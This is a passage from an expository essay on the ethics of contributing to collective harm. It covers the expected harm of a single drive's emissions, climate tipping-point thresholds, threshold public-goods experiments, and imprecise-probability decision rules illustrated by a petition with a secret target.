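Bakshi objects to a similar step in Broome's argument. Broome measures the expected harm of a drive by the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from one more tonne. One model calculates it by adding a billion tonnes of carbon to the emissions of 2001 and dividing the extra harm by a billion. Sceptics already accept that a billion tonnes do harm, so Bakshi thinks it begs the question to assume that each small act does its share of that harm.

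The objection is right that the argument relies on an assumption, but a driver's ignorance supports that assumption, just as a chicken buyer's does. The IPCC's estimate of total human carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2019 has a margin of error of 240 billion tonnes either way, and forecasts of the future total are even less certain. The driver's uncertainty about the total is much wider than the range over which harm is averaged, so she should expect to do about the average harm.

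There is a better reason to doubt that she does 14.1 kilograms' worth of harm. If she doesn't buy the petrol, it becomes slightly cheaper and someone else may burn it. How much less the world burns depends on how producers and other drivers respond to the price:

share of the saving that remains = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which production falls when the price falls by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which other people's consumption rises. If s and d are equal, half the saving remains, so the expected harm of the drive is half what it would otherwise be.

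Hiller thinks the marginal effect probably isn't very different from the average, partly because drivers respond little to prices in the short run. But he says oil producers also respond little, since they keep pumping once they have paid for their wells. The formula depends on the ratio between the two responses, so if both are small, the share that remains could still be high or low. His argument is stronger for the long run, when lower demand discourages producers from opening new fields.

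Asker and Stefánsson describe a driver who might count other people's emissions as well as her own. She believes that if she decides to allow herself a Sunday drive, other people like her will probably decide the same. Her decision is evidence that they will drive, though it doesn't cause them to. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of it would be, counts their emissions against her drive. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of her own drive, and all the calculations of expected harm here use it.

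### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky's main argument would matter even if everyone agreed on the expected harm. In Nefsky's example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic highway on most Sundays, just for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, cycles nearly everywhere and occasionally drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. Nefsky thinks it is obvious that Lavish acts wrongly by living this way and that Green's rare drives are permissible.

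Expected harm can't easily justify both verdicts. Suppose one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as one of Lavish's, and their alternatives are equally good. The two drives then have the same expected value, so either both women act wrongly by driving or neither does, depending on whether the expected harm is large enough to outweigh the pleasure.

Nefsky considers several replies. One is that Lavish deserves more criticism because she does wrong far more often than Green, but this still implies that Green's rare drive is wrong. Another is that Green may enjoy her outing more because it is rare. But she may not, since Lavish may love her familiar Sunday route and Green may have good hikes closer to home. A third is to judge their whole lives instead of single drives. This doesn't help, because on a standard view of expected utility, Lavish's pattern of driving can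 be wrong only if some of the drives in it are.

The dilemma is real, but it is less damaging to expected value than Nefsky suggests. If a drive does $2 of expected harm and is worth $20 to either woman, both may take it, and Lavish may take one every Sunday. She would still act wrongly whenever she emitted a lot for very little benefit, for instance by heating the pool when nobody wanted to swim or driving to a shop when she would enjoy the walk just as much. Her way of life, as Nefsky describes it, probably includes many such acts, and Green's includes few. But expected value can't treat two equally harmful and equally pleasant drives differently just because one driver has emitted more in the past.

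Nefsky proposes an obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time. Green can take her drive without breaking this obligation, while Lavish breaks it through the whole pattern of her life, even if no single drive is wrong. This fits how many people think about their carbon footprints. Nefsky leaves the question of how low is low enough to more specific theories, and anyone who bases the limit only on harm would have to explain why Green's next drive matters less than Lavish's.

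Nefsky also says that it would be reasonable to forbid Green's drive if it had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm. So part of her case depends on the chance being tiny, and someone who accepts expected value will ask how large the possible harm is before agreeing that Green need do little to avoid a tiny chance of it. But Nefsky wants an answer that fits our judgments about both women, and she isn't trying to persuade people who already accept expected value.

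Hiller accepts the more demanding conclusion that even an ordinary Sunday drive is wrong. But he thinks this conclusion should make little difference to a consequentialist, because giving money to people in extreme poverty prevents far more harm than giving up Sunday drives.

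## Climate tipping points: one large threshold at an unknown temperature

Economists' climate damage curves have no large steps, but the climate itself may have some. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) defines a tipping point as a level of warming beyond which a change in part of the climate system keeps itself going and has substantial effects.

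As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Once the surface falls below a critical height, the ice keeps disappearing even if the warming stops or reverses. Losing all of it would raise sea level by about 7 metres over 1,000 to 10,000 years. In West Antarctica, most of the ice rests on ground below sea level, and in places the ground slopes down towards the interior. As the edge of the ice retreats down such a slope, the ice there gets thicker and more of it flows into the ocean, so the edge retreats further. On coral reefs, heat makes corals expel the algae they live on, and if too many corals die, other algae take over and stop corals from growing back. The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, depends on cold, salty water sinking in the far north, and fresh meltwater can hinder this sinking.

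The table compares the 2022 estimates of the warming at which each would tip with those in *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*.

| Part of the climate | 2022 range (best estimate) | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3°C (1.5°C) | 0.8–3.4°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C (1.5°C) | 1–3°C, but even 1°C may not be safe |
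| Warm-water coral reefs | 1–2°C (1.5°C) | best estimate 1.2°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4–8°C (4°C) | could tip at current warming, but very uncertain |

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) puts current warming at about 1.3 to 1.4°C in its announcement of the 2025 report, *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*. That is above the best estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs and within the estimated range for both ice sheets.

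These ranges don't show how likely each temperature is to be the threshold. The 2025 chapter expresses high confidence that both ice sheets have tipping points, but this means only that they could tip under plausible future conditions, not that they probably will.

Some parts of the climate that change a lot may have no large threshold. Scientists now expect Arctic summer sea ice to shrink almost in proportion to warming, though they once thought it had a tipping point. Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, has many small thresholds. It thaws abruptly in many separate places, and these local collapses add up to a nearly steady loss.

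### From a step to a slope

As with the town's sandbags, uncertainty about the threshold makes the expected harm change gradually rather than in a single step. Suppose that crossing one tipping point would cost the world $50 trillion, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 3°C, the range for West Antarctica. The chance of crossing it is 25 percent if warming peaks at 1.5°C, 50 percent at 2°C and 75 percent at 2.5°C. Within that range, each additional degree of warming therefore adds $25 trillion to the expected loss.

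One more tonne of carbon dioxide moves the peak slightly up this line:

expected harm of one tonne = loss × threshold density at the peak × warming per tonne

= $50 trillion × 0.5 per °C × 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C ≈ $11

The threshold density is 0.5 per degree because the range is two degrees wide. The warming per tonne is the IPCC's central estimate. The loss figure is invented, so the $11 is only an illustration.

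The tonne has about a 1 in 4.4 trillion chance of triggering the tipping point, so its expected harm is about $11. Warming the planet by two degrees would take about 4.4 trillion tonnes, so $11 is also an equal share of the $50 trillion in harm. Hiller's Sunday drive adds about 16 cents of expected harm from the tipping point, on top of any harm that rises smoothly with warming.

The calculation uses the peak temperature because some of these changes are practically irreversible. In one model cited in the 2025 chapter, once southern Greenland has lost enough ice, regrowing it would take tens of thousands of years and require less greenhouse gas in the air than there was before industrialisation. Emissions that push the peak over such a threshold therefore cause the harm, rather than just making it start a few microseconds early. The length of the warm period also matters. Greenland seems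 to have lost more ice in one past warm period than in another largely because the warmth lasted longer, so a brief overshoot may do less damage than a long one.

Uncertainty about peak warming can produce the same slope as uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose that, as in an election, the threshold were known and only the total were uncertain. Scientists might know that the threshold was exactly 2.5°C but forecast peak warming as a bell curve with a mean of 2°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The probability density of the peak at 2.5°C would then be 0.48 per degree, and a tonne would again do about $11 of expected harm.

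### When the threshold probably lies elsewhere

A tonne does $11 of expected harm only if peak warming falls where the threshold could plausibly be. The next table holds the loss at $50 trillion and peak warming at 2°C, and varies only the beliefs about where the threshold lies.

| Belief about the threshold | Density at 2°C | Expected harm of one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 1 to 3°C | 0.5 | $11 |
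| Equally likely anywhere from 1.4 to 8°C | 0.15 | $3.40 |
| Bell curve around 2°C, standard deviation 0.2°C | 2.0 | $45 |
| Bell curve around 1.2°C, standard deviation 0.2°C | 0.0007 | 1.5 cents |
| Bell curve around 4°C, standard deviation 0.5°C | 0.0003 | 0.6 cents |

Someone with either of the last two beliefs is like Richard's customer, who knows that T-shirt sales are nowhere near the level at which Richard prints more. One belief implies that the world has almost certainly crossed the threshold by the time it reaches 2°C, and the other implies that it almost certainly hasn't.

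That much confidence about the climate is hard to justify. Between the two assessments, the best estimate of the threshold for coral reefs fell from 1.5 to 1.2°C. One modelling study suggests that part of West Antarctica may already have passed its tipping point, while another finds that it hasn't. If someone thinks there is just a 5 percent chance that her bell curve is wrong, and that the threshold could then be anywhere from 0 to 10°C, the expected harm of emitting a tonne is at least 11 cents.

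We may not learn the threshold's temperature from experience soon either, because Antarctic ice responds so slowly that the full effects of past warming may take centuries to appear. The world could cross the threshold without anyone noticing at the time. If we knew that West Antarctica hadn't tipped at 1.4°C, we could rule out the bottom of its range. The same total probability would then be spread over the remaining 1.6 degrees, and the expected harm of a tonne would rise from $11 to $14.

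Further warming can still do harm after a threshold has been passed. Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe coral reefs as tipping locally and in regional clusters, so the 1.2°C figure is a summary of many separate thresholds, some of which have not yet been passed. An ice sheet that has passed its threshold also collapses faster at higher temperatures. So even people who say it is too late for the reefs or the ice have a reason to limit warming, though the single-step calculation doesn't capture it.

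The thresholds can also move. According to modelling cited in the 2025 chapter, large parts of the Amazon rainforest would die back at 3.7 to 4.0°C of warming if nobody cleared any more of it, but at only 1.5 to 1.9°C if people cleared 22 to 28 percent. Clearing forest therefore narrows the gap between the temperature and the threshold, as emissions do. Tipping one part of the climate can also bring another closer to its threshold, so adding up separate estimates of each part's expected harm may underestimate the total.

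### Ten players and 150 poker chips

The $11 counts everyone's losses equally. Governments mostly care about their own countries' losses, and an uncertain threshold affects their reasons quite differently.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. The students heard nothing about the climate. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, though neither was binding.

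With the threshold at 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all of them reached it. A further 20 groups knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all of them suffered the loss. Sixteen had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had a chance of at most 20 percent.

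The payoffs explain much of this. When the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, a player's own 15 chips cost her €6. If she holds back even one, the group misses the threshold and she loses €15. She therefore has a strong selfish reason to contribute, as long as she trusts the others to do so. If they contribute nothing, her chips can't save the group, so everyone giving nothing is also a stable outcome. Talking beforehand helps the players settle on the better outcome, and 98 percent of those who knew the threshold contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

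When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. This reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who buys the chip, and every chip also pays her 5 cents, so she gains 20 cents. If she cares only about her own money, she won't pay €1 for the chip. But it is worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in all, so an impartial player, who cares equally about everyone's money, would buy it.

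In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg worked out how wide the range can be before selfish players give up. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth

€0.05 + €15/R

to the player who buys it. This covers the price of €1 only if R is at most 15.8. They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten players for each, and reused their earlier results for the narrowest and the widest.

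| Threshold | Worth of an expensive chip to its buyer | Worth to the whole group | Average contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if decisive | €150.50 if decisive | 151 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 154 chips | 4 groups were safe and 6 had a chance of 30 to 80 percent |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 117 chips | no group had a chance |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 113 chips | no group had a chance |
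| 100–200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 77 chips | 1 group had a chance of 7 percent |

The values in the second and third columns apply when the total is within the range. Cooperation collapsed as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. In every row, an expensive chip was worth far more to the group than its price, so players who cared equally about everyone could have made themselves safe even with the widest range. The group that contributed the most in the 140–160 game gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

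With the widest range, purely selfish players should have contributed nothing, but the most common contribution was ten chips, the full cheap supply. A cheap chip cost its buyer 10 cents and returned only 5 cents to her, but it was worth 50 cents to the group. Many players seem to have been willing to help the group when it cost them little.

Even an impartial player would have had no reason to buy expensive chips in most of the groups that failed. Suppose she expected the other nine players to contribute 70 chips. If she contributed all 20 of hers, the pool would still hold only 90, and the threshold, though very uncertain, was at least 100. An expensive chip would therefore not have changed the chance of the loss. It would have cost her €1 and brought the group only 50 cents, so she should have bought only the cheap chips.

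### Unknown probabilities and early warnings

The students who faced an uncertain threshold knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Nobody knows that much about a real ice sheet's threshold, so Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, ran a game in which some players didn't know the probabilities.

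The experimenters divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's fund. If the fund didn't reach a threshold by the end, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For another ten, it was equally likely to be any of 13 amounts from €0 to €240. For the last ten, a student in another room distributed 52 balls among those 13 amounts however he or she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew how the student had distributed the balls.

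| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| The probabilities | €101 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Only the range | €83 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that knew the probabilities did better than their success rate suggests. Complete safety would have cost them all €240 they had, and the more they paid, the less they had left to lose. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that a group would have done best by paying €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Selfish players would have paid at most €40 between them. The groups paid €101 on average, close to the best amount, so their lower success rate is little evidence of selfishness. In the poker-chip games, a group always did best by making itself completely safe, so falling short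 was a failure to cooperate.

The evidence that unknown probabilities make things worse than known ones is suggestive at best. The average fell from €101 to €83, but with only ten groups of each kind, the difference isn't statistically significant after controlling for the groups' proposals and first payments. First-round payments mattered more than what players said. The group that ended with €26 had started with €6, and the one that ended with €118 had started with €14. When the players didn't know the probabilities, 40 percent said afterwards that they had paid less than they planned because others paid little, compared with 3 percent when they knew the threshold.

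Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a threshold approaches, for instance by noticing that part of the climate recovers more slowly from disturbances. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether such a warning would help if it came late. They ran almost the same ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, again in groups of six, with $40 per person. For some groups, the threshold could at first be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, these groups learned without notice that the range was narrower.

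| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90 percent |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42 percent |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38 percent |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61 percent |

The narrow warning produced a statistically significant increase in contributions in the second half of the game. It also raised the chance of avoiding the loss from 42 to 61 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant. With the wide warning, groups paid a little more but had a slightly lower chance of avoiding the loss, because the warning ruled out the lowest thresholds. A group that pays $109 has a 45 percent chance of reaching a threshold between $0 and $240, but only a 35 percent chance if the threshold lies between $84 and $156.

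Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 needed to eliminate the risk. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, though another $2 from each player would have made them safe.

Threshold uncertainty harmed cooperation less in these ten-round games than in the poker-chip games, where players chose only once. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none. An uncertain tipping point may therefore lead countries to cut emissions more than they would if they expected only gradual harm, but less than they would if they knew where it was.

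### What a country gains from its own cuts

The same arithmetic applies to countries. Suppose a country would bear 2 percent of the $50 trillion loss from crossing a tipping point and can avoid emitting 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for $5 a tonne, or $50 billion in all.

Suppose everyone knows the threshold, and the other countries' cuts will keep the world just below it as long as this country makes its own. Breaking its promise would then cost this country $1 trillion, so it has good reason to pay the $50 billion even if its government cares about nobody else.

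If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3°C, and warming will peak within that range, the cuts lower the chance of crossing it by 0.225 percentage points. That is worth about $112 billion to the world but only $2.25 billion to the country, so an impartial government would still make the cuts and a self-interested one would not. If every government is self-interested, they will together cross thresholds that all of them would have paid to avoid.

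Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that treaties should give self-interested governments another reason to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't take part. If a country would lose more from such restrictions than from cutting its emissions, it gains by joining once enough others have joined. This is true even if nobody knows where the tipping point is.

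## When no single probability fits the threshold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that 75 percent may sound like a reasonable level of confidence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, but it is hard to see why it should be 75 and not 75.001. Exact probabilities are also hard to justify for many thresholds. In one of the tipping-point games, some players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, and people deciding whether to contribute to something large often don't know either.

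Many philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set contains every function that her evidence leaves open, and her credences are imprecise where these functions assign different probabilities to the same claim. On this view, even a perfect reasoner who had the same evidence and knew her own mind would have no grounds for picking one function.

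A set of probability functions can represent a difference in evidence that a single probability does not. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should be about 50 percent confident that it will land heads next time. Someone who knows only that the coin may be biased, but not which way or how much, has no reason to favour either side, so on the standard view she should also be 50 percent confident. If we use sets instead, all of the first person's functions give heads a probability of 50 percent, while the second person's may give it anything from 0 to 100 percent.

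### A petition with a secret target

Suppose a mayor has privately decided how many signatures it will take to save a park. The number is from 1 to 1,000. Mira reaches the petition just as it closes, with 400 names on it, so hers would be the 401st and last. Saving the park is worth 100,000 units, and she would lose 10 units by signing because she would miss her bus. Her signature makes a difference only if the mayor's number is exactly 401.

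Mira knows little about the mayor, and three probability functions are consistent with her evidence. On the first, every threshold from 1 to 1,000 signatures is equally likely, so her signature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the park and an expected benefit of 100 units. On the second, the mayor takes after a predecessor who gave in at around 400 signatures, and every threshold from 381 to 430 is equally likely. Her chance is 1 in 50 and the expected benefit is 2,000 units. On the third, he takes after another predecessor, who held out for more than 900 signatures. The chance that his threshold is 401 is perhaps 1 in a billion, and the expected benefit is 0.0001 units.

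She could average across the two targets, but she would need a weight for each. With equal weights, the expected benefit is 700 units. Even if she gave the low target a weight of only 1 percent, the expected benefit would be 20 units, twice the cost of signing. In the same way, a small doubt about the sales forecast set a minimum for the expected effect of buying one of Richard's T-shirts. But someone with imprecise credences may deny that her evidence supports any particular weight, even 1 percent, and without a weight there is no such minimum.

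Mira has no reason to favour any number, but she can describe that ignorance in more than one way. If she treats every number as equally likely, the expected benefit of signing is 100 units. She could instead consider the share each signature supplies of what it takes to persuade the mayor, which is 1/T if he needs T signatures. If she treats every value of this share from 1/1,000 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that his number is 401 is only about 1 in 160,000, and the expected benefit falls to 0.6 units. Both descriptions concern the same quantity, but signing is worth 10 units only under the first. The philosopher Jake Chandler uses this kind of example to argue that a single probability function can't represent suspended judgement.

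Even precise probabilities for the total and for the threshold may not give Mira a precise chance of being decisive, because that chance also depends on how the two are related. Suppose she signs before the count is known. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance that exactly 400 other people will sign and a 1 percent chance that the mayor's number is 401. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If she has no idea whether they are related, the chance could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. It was zero for the visitor to the bridge, because the engineers had set the limit with the traffic in mind.

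### What the rules tell her

The table gives the expected value of Mira's options under each function, after costs. The petition may already have enough signatures without her, but under any one function that possibility adds the same value to every option, so the table leaves it out. The middle option is to send an unreliable neighbour, which costs 5 units and results in a signature one time in three.

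| Option | Any number equally likely | Low target | High target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 90 | 1,990 | −10 |
| Send the neighbour | 28 | 662 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The least controversial rule is unanimity. If one option is better than every other on every function in the set, she should choose it. No option here meets that condition, so unanimity doesn't determine what she should do.

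Maximality permits any option that no single rival beats on every function. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes it as one natural generalisation of maximising expected value. It permits Mira to sign, because doing nothing is better only if the target is high, and it permits her to do nothing, because signing is better only on the other two functions. It also permits her to send the neighbour. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option must be best on at least one function. This rules out sending the neighbour, which is never the best option, but still permits the other two.

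Under the rule of worst expected value, Mira finds the lowest expected value of each option and chooses the option for which it is highest. The high target is the worst case whether or not she signs, and in that case signing loses her 10 units, so she should do nothing. The rule's caution is misplaced here, because it protects her from missing her bus for nothing but gives no weight to the 2,000 units her signature would be worth if the target were low.

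Mira's signature does some good under all three functions, so she should sign under every rule if signing costs nothing. At a cost of 10 units, signing is worthwhile only if its chance of saving the park is better than 1 in 10,000, and the functions differ on whether it is. Reducing the cost to 5 units wouldn't settle whether she should sign. Mira therefore isn't indifferent between signing and doing nothing, because if she were, that small improvement would have broken the tie.

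Now suppose that a long petition may also provoke a developer into suing the town, doing 100,000 units of harm, and that on the high-target function the 401st signature has a 1 in 500 chance of triggering the lawsuit. On that function, signing does 200 units of expected harm. Signing now does expected good on some functions and expected harm on others, so there is no unanimous verdict even if signing is no burden to Mira. Maximality now also permits her to talk a friend into crossing out his name, since that would have roughly the opposite effects. Much the same may be true of AI safety research that could backfire.

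### Nye's joyride

Nye uses unanimity to defend the appeal to expected harm against an objection from the philosopher Bernward Gesang. Gesang thinks it may be impossible, not just unlikely, for a small emission to make a morally relevant difference. Nye replies that Gesang has shown at most that the climate may be partly a matter of chance, so that nothing settles what would have happened without a given drive. If the chances are precise, we can calculate with them as usual. If they aren't, Nye turns to an idea from the philosopher Susanna Rinard.

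Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness, where each probability function in the set is one acceptable way of making the person's beliefs precise. An act is definitely permissible if it is permissible on every function, and definitely impermissible if it is impermissible on every function. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. In Mira's original case, signing and doing nothing are both indeterminate in this way, whereas maximality permits both.

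Nye needs only the part of this that nearly everyone accepts, which is that an act is wrong if its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit on every probability function. He imagines a joyride with a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million of causing a flood that shortens 100 people's lives by 80 years each. The flood would take about 70 million hours of life in total, so the expected loss is between 7 and 70 hours. Nye gives the range as 7 to 70 days, which is 24 times too high. His conclusion still holds, because a pleasant drive is hardly worth even seven hours of somebody's life.

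The argument works because even the lowest figure in the range is large. If the chance might be as low as 1 in 10 billion, the lowest expected loss would be about 25 seconds, and many people would think the drive was worth that. Nye also says that even the tiniest probability of influencing a vast catastrophe could outweigh the benefit of an emission. It could, but if the probabilities given by the functions in the set have no lower limit above zero, some functions will always give a probability too small to outweigh that benefit.

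He extends this reasoning to vague harms, such as the pain of the victims of Parfit's torture machine. Even if there is no fact about how much pain each switch adds, every acceptable way of making this precise divides the same total pain among the thousand steps. A torturer who is equally likely to be responsible for any of the steps therefore does a thousandth of the total harm in expectation, as in Hedden's calculation. With a thousand victims, that is as much expected harm as torturing one person fully.

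Like Hedden's argument, this works only if the torturer has no idea how many others will flip their switches. If she knew that exactly 400 others had, she would be responsible for one particular step, and it is vague how much of the pain is due to that step.

### When a contributor knows her position

Nye says we don't know the real chances in the climate system well enough to apply unanimity directly. All we know, he thinks, is that an emission's chance of doing harm is proportional to its size. He concludes that we should use Hiller's method, which multiplies the expected harm of all emissions by one emission's share of the total.

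"Proportional to its size" can mean two things. The first is that doubling a small act roughly doubles its chance of making the difference, which is a safe assumption. If Mira could sign twice, her chance of saving the park would roughly double on each of the three functions, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 or from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. Hiller's method also assumes the second, that the next contribution has the same chance as the average one. A thousand signatures would certainly save the park, so the method puts Mira's share of the benefit at 100 units. This is right if every number is equally likely, but 20 times too low if the target is low and about a million times too high if it is high. Mira also knows her place in the queue, which changes her chance.

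Suppose instead that she signs online and can't see the count. She thinks the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, whatever the mayor's number is. She knows no more about the mayor's number than before, but her chance of being decisive is now 1 in 1,000 on all three functions, because that is the chance that the other signatures fall exactly one short of it. The expected benefit is 100 units on every function, so she should sign under unanimity.

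The problem returns if she has even a rough idea of her position. If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 300 to 499, the expected benefit is 100 units on the first function, 500 units with a low target, and almost nothing with a high target.

Nye's assumption is therefore reasonable for a chicken buyer and for climate harms that come from many scattered thresholds. It is less reasonable for a single large tipping point, because people have some idea where warming will peak, and the admissible functions may assign widely different probabilities to the threshold lying near that peak.

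Mira might do better to look for evidence about the mayor. Suppose she has ruled out the first function, and her credence in the low target ranges from 0.1 percent to 90 percent across the set, with the rest on the high target. At the bottom of the range, signing has an expected benefit of only 2 units. The mayor's clerk then gives a hint that is nine times as likely if the target is low as if it is high. The bottom of the range rises to about 0.9 percent and the expected benefit there rises to about 18 units, so signing is now the better choice under every function.

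This would not have worked if the range had started at zero. A function that gives the high target a probability of 100 percent will still do so after any hint, so the set can never become unanimous. Philosophers call this belief inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard concludes that complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 100 percent, is never a legitimate state of belief. If she is right, people who contribute to something with an unknown threshold can often get past a deadlock by learning more, though the evidence has to be strong if the range starts very close to zero.

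### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. He admits that such credences look natural. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems absurd to have a precise degree of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste. But he thinks nobody can explain how imprecise credences should guide choices.

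Suppose someone's probability for rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent. She knows she will be offered two bets in quick succession, and her beliefs about the rain won't change between them.

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 | from −$5 to $12.50 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 | from −$7.50 to $10 |

Together the bets guarantee a gain of $5. A person with a single probability always accepts at least one of them, because A is worth taking if rain is less than 60 percent likely and B if it is more than 40 percent likely. But under maximality she may refuse A when it is offered and then refuse B, which leaves her with nothing when she could have had $5 for certain. Elga finds this plainly irrational.

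Elga considers several ways she could avoid refusing both bets. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, but then her evidence would determine an exact price for every bet, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't determine an exact probability as well. Refusing A could narrow her range and make her more confident of rain, but turning down a bet is no evidence about the weather. She could also follow a rule against refusing both. He objects that if she cares only about money, B offers her the same prospects whether or not she was offered A first, so her earlier refusal can't make it irrational to refuse B.

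That last step is the weakest part of the argument, since a person who knows that both bets are coming can consider the second when she decides on the first. Bradley (2019) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* how this works for someone who judges each option by its worst expected value. If she has accepted A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone might be a bad bet. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. She can foresee this, so she accepts A. Several philosophers raised this point, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga conceded it in an erratum.

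Others have designed new decision rules. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, compares the choice to a moral dilemma. As Bradley describes Moss's view, a person with a set of probability functions identifies with one of them, acts on it, and seldom switches to another. That person won't refuse both bets, because no function in the set recommends it. On Rinard's view, it is indeterminate whether refusing either bet is permissible, but refusing both is definitely impermissible.

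Bradley objects that Moss's and Rinard's rules forbid a common and apparently sensible pattern of choices. For example, an urn might hold 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the odds of the bets they choose. No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The rules therefore forbid the pattern even when the two bets are on separate draws. The objection matters to people who adopted imprecise credences to justify such preferences, but less to those who adopted them because the evidence is thin.

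Elga's argument has a further limit for collective harm, because precise probabilities keep one person's choices consistent with each other but can't do that for the choices of a thousand separate contributors. He allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different precise probabilities. If Mira thinks rain is 70 percent likely and is offered only bet A, she will refuse it. If her brother thinks rain is 30 percent likely and is offered only bet B, he will refuse that. The family then misses a certain $5, although both of them have precise probabilities.

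### Cluelessness

The disagreement so far has been about a threshold, but the same problem arises on a much larger scale for everything else an act may lead to. *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) sets out an argument by the philosopher James Lenman. A drive delays other drivers by a few seconds, which affects when some couple conceives and therefore which child is born. That child then affects who else is born. Over centuries, a trivial act may create some tyrants and prevent others. If these effects outweigh everything we can foresee, a consequentialist seems to have no idea what she ought to do.

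In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In simple cases, we have no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one. A drive is as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause it, so these possibilities cancel, like the storms that a drive might start or stop. Greaves sees no problem with treating such possibilities as equally likely. In complex cases, we have definite reasons to expect lasting good effects and lasting bad ones, and we don't know how to weigh them. For instance, preventing deaths from malaria may leave the world with a larger population, and there are arguments both for and against that being good.

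Mira's petition becomes a complex case once it may provoke a lawsuit. She can't assume that the chance of saving the park and the chance of a lawsuit cancel out, because they have different causes and she has evidence about each.

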